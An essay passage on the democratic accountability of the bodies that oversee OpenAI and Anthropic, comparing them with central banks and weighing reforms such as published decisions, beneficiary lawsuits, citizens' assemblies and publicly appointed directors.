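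Ben Bernanke needed a president's nomination and the Senate's approval to lead the Federal Reserve. The Senate confirmed him for a second term in 2010 by 70 votes to 30, and he had to answer questions in Congress regularly. He joined Anthropic's trust in 2026 and may be just as good at that job, but he needed only the other trustees' votes to get it, not the approval of any elected official.

Central banks also have clearer goals than the OpenAI Foundation. In Britain the elected government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. Anyone can check whether the bank has succeeded, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide both what counts as a benefit to humanity and how to achieve it, and the public has no comparable figure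 for judging whether they have failed.

Legislators can rewrite a central bank's goal, and they can pass a new law if they dislike how a court interpreted an old one. They can also regulate OpenAI and Anthropic like other companies, and elected attorneys general won conditions from OpenAI. But no legislature created either guardian body or chose its goal.

Defenders can point out that no legislature represents humanity. Congress answers to Americans, whereas the Foundation's mission lets its directors give the interests of a farmer in Bangladesh as much weight as those of a voter in Ohio. This is an advantage of the mission, but the farmer cannot find out whether the directors weigh those interests equally.

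Guardians would also need less of a public mandate if elected governments set minimum rules and guardians could only be stricter. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Amodei told Cooper he had always favored regulation. Then a careless guardian could not approve anything the law forbade. Voters could still disagree with guardians over a legal release, or over a halt that the law did not require.

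### A release most people oppose

Suppose OpenAI has a model that can do most of the work of accountants, paralegals and call-center staff. Tests find no unusual danger. The Foundation's directors believe cheaper services will help humanity, but 70% of people polled around the world oppose releasing the model.

If polls showed that most of the public opposed releasing a model, the company could still release it. The safety committee would have no safety reason to stop the release, and the company's directors may count the revenue as a reason to go ahead. Opponents could write to the attorneys general, but directors who judge honestly and carefully have not breached their duties. Those duties concern what benefits people, which may differ from what people want. The directors could treat the polls as evidence and still conclude that most of the public is wrong.

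The result at Anthropic would be the same if the trustees and founders agreed on the release, and no attorney general supervises the trust. Opponents could not block the release by buying shares, because the founders control the general vote. At either company, opponents would need a new law or some other government action, just as they would if the company had no guardians.

### A release most people want

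Suppose a model could diagnose illnesses well enough to help people who have no doctor, and 80% of the public wants it. The guardians have seen evidence that the model could also help someone design a deadly virus, but they can't publish the details without helping attackers.

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release, and patients have no right of appeal. If the committee gives in, it will probably be to engineers threatening to leave or to investors, as in 2023, rather than to patients who want the model.

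Anthropic's trustees cannot order a halt, and the directors they can count on cannot win a board vote alone. So if the founders wanted to release the model, patients might well get it, but nobody at Anthropic would have had to consider what the patients wanted.

Many people would be grateful for OpenAI's committee in this case. It knows something the public doesn't, and wrongly blocking a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a company can release a blocked model next year but can't fully recall one that people have already used. But some people would go undiagnosed while the model was blocked.

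In the accountants' case, the disagreement is about what sort of working life people want. The guardians have no secret evidence about that, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over it. Guardians who override the public to block a dangerous model are therefore easier to defend than guardians who allow a change most people reject. However, the public can't tell whether blocking a model was justified if it never learns the reasons.

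### Publishing decisions

Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require OpenAI's safety committee to document, as it makes them, important decisions such as whether to release a model. The records would have to show that the committee had considered only the mission. The group also wants OpenAI to tell the public how directors who sit on both boards manage their conflicting duties. Reich similarly recommends that large foundations publish long-term impact statements and let outside experts review their strategies.

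In the diagnosis case, the committee could immediately announce that it had blocked a model because of a biological risk, and release the evidence once it was safe. The Federal Reserve already uses such delays, publishing minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years.

Publishing the guardians' reasons is probably the least burdensome reform, though it would take staff time and might teach competitors something useful. Lawyers might also make the published reasons too cautious to explain much. Reich warns that foundations worried about their reputations avoid risks, and a safety committee with the same worry might approve whatever was popular. Guardians would have to explain themselves, but the public still could not replace them.

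### Letting beneficiaries sue

OpenAI's critics seem to have put more effort into pressing the attorneys general to act than into seeking a general right for beneficiaries to sue. Courts in some states already let people with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a home it runs, bring certain claims. A legislature could go further and let any group of 10,000 people ask a judge to hear a claim that the safety committee had ignored evidence. To discourage suits for money, the law could let the judge issue orders but not award damages.

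This would help most when an attorney general refused to act on a strong case. It would not change either of the disputed releases, because the guardians considered the evidence honestly in both. It could also be expensive, since competitors might pay for lawsuits and both supporters and opponents of a release could sue over it. Guardians would then answer to judges, who are no more able than directors to say what most benefits humanity.

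### Citizens' assemblies with real power

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who study a question and then make recommendations or decisions. AI companies have tried related ideas but kept the decisions for themselves. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. The program was "purely advisory", according to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* includes the complaint that companies choose the questions and leave out important ones.

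In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a representative assembly of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, which are documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies, researchers and members of the public who gathered enough signatures could submit proposals. A company would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions only if it wanted certain federal contracts.

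Frazier's assembly would give citizens some control over how models behave, but not over whether a company releases them. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further by proposing that citizens set safety limits for all AI companies and experts implement them. Landemore wants a worldwide process, starting with an online consultation and ending in a global citizens' assembly. Its conclusions would not be legally binding, but she hopes they will gain moral force over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

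The OpenAI Foundation could use an assembly for the questions on which its own judgment has least authority. For example, it might promise to follow an assembly's decision on how far OpenAI's models should replace human workers, which would have made a difference in the accountants' case. An assembly would be much less useful in the diagnosis case, because its members would need weeks of preparation and access to dangerous information.

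Assemblies can also get public opinion wrong. If 55% of the public favored a proposal, a random group of 100 people would lack a majority for it about 18% of the time, before any discussion. A larger group would reduce that risk but cost more. Whoever writes the briefing materials can influence the result, and Frazier would give that job to experts from government and industry.

### Publicly appointed directors and trustees

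Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to The New Atlantis. Bernie Sanders has a more concrete plan to give the government half the shares of large AI companies and seats on their boards. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* presents those seats as the way to give the public a say in what the companies do, in addition to dividends. Altman told Sanders that he supported a public stake in principle, but not one of 50%, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026).

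How much influence the public gains depends on which seats it fills. If elected officials appointed two of the Foundation's eleven directors, those two could ask awkward questions but would lose any vote in which the other nine voted together. At Anthropic, a single seat might be enough to change a decision. A public appointee in the seventh seat, which the trust cannot fill alone, would have the deciding vote whenever the trust's other directors and the founders' directors disagreed. That vote could have settled the diagnosis case, but not the accountants' case, in which the trustees and founders agreed.

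Public appointment would expose a company's board to political pressure. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, attacked Sanders's plan and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A legislature could appoint directors without taking shares, which would avoid the conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it. But an official might still appoint a loyal supporter, or someone who would rush out a popular model before an election.

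Long terms would help, as they do at central banks. If the president nominated a director for a single six-year term, with Senate approval, the director could ignore the next election without fear of losing reappointment. But voters who regretted the choice might have to wait six years for a better one.
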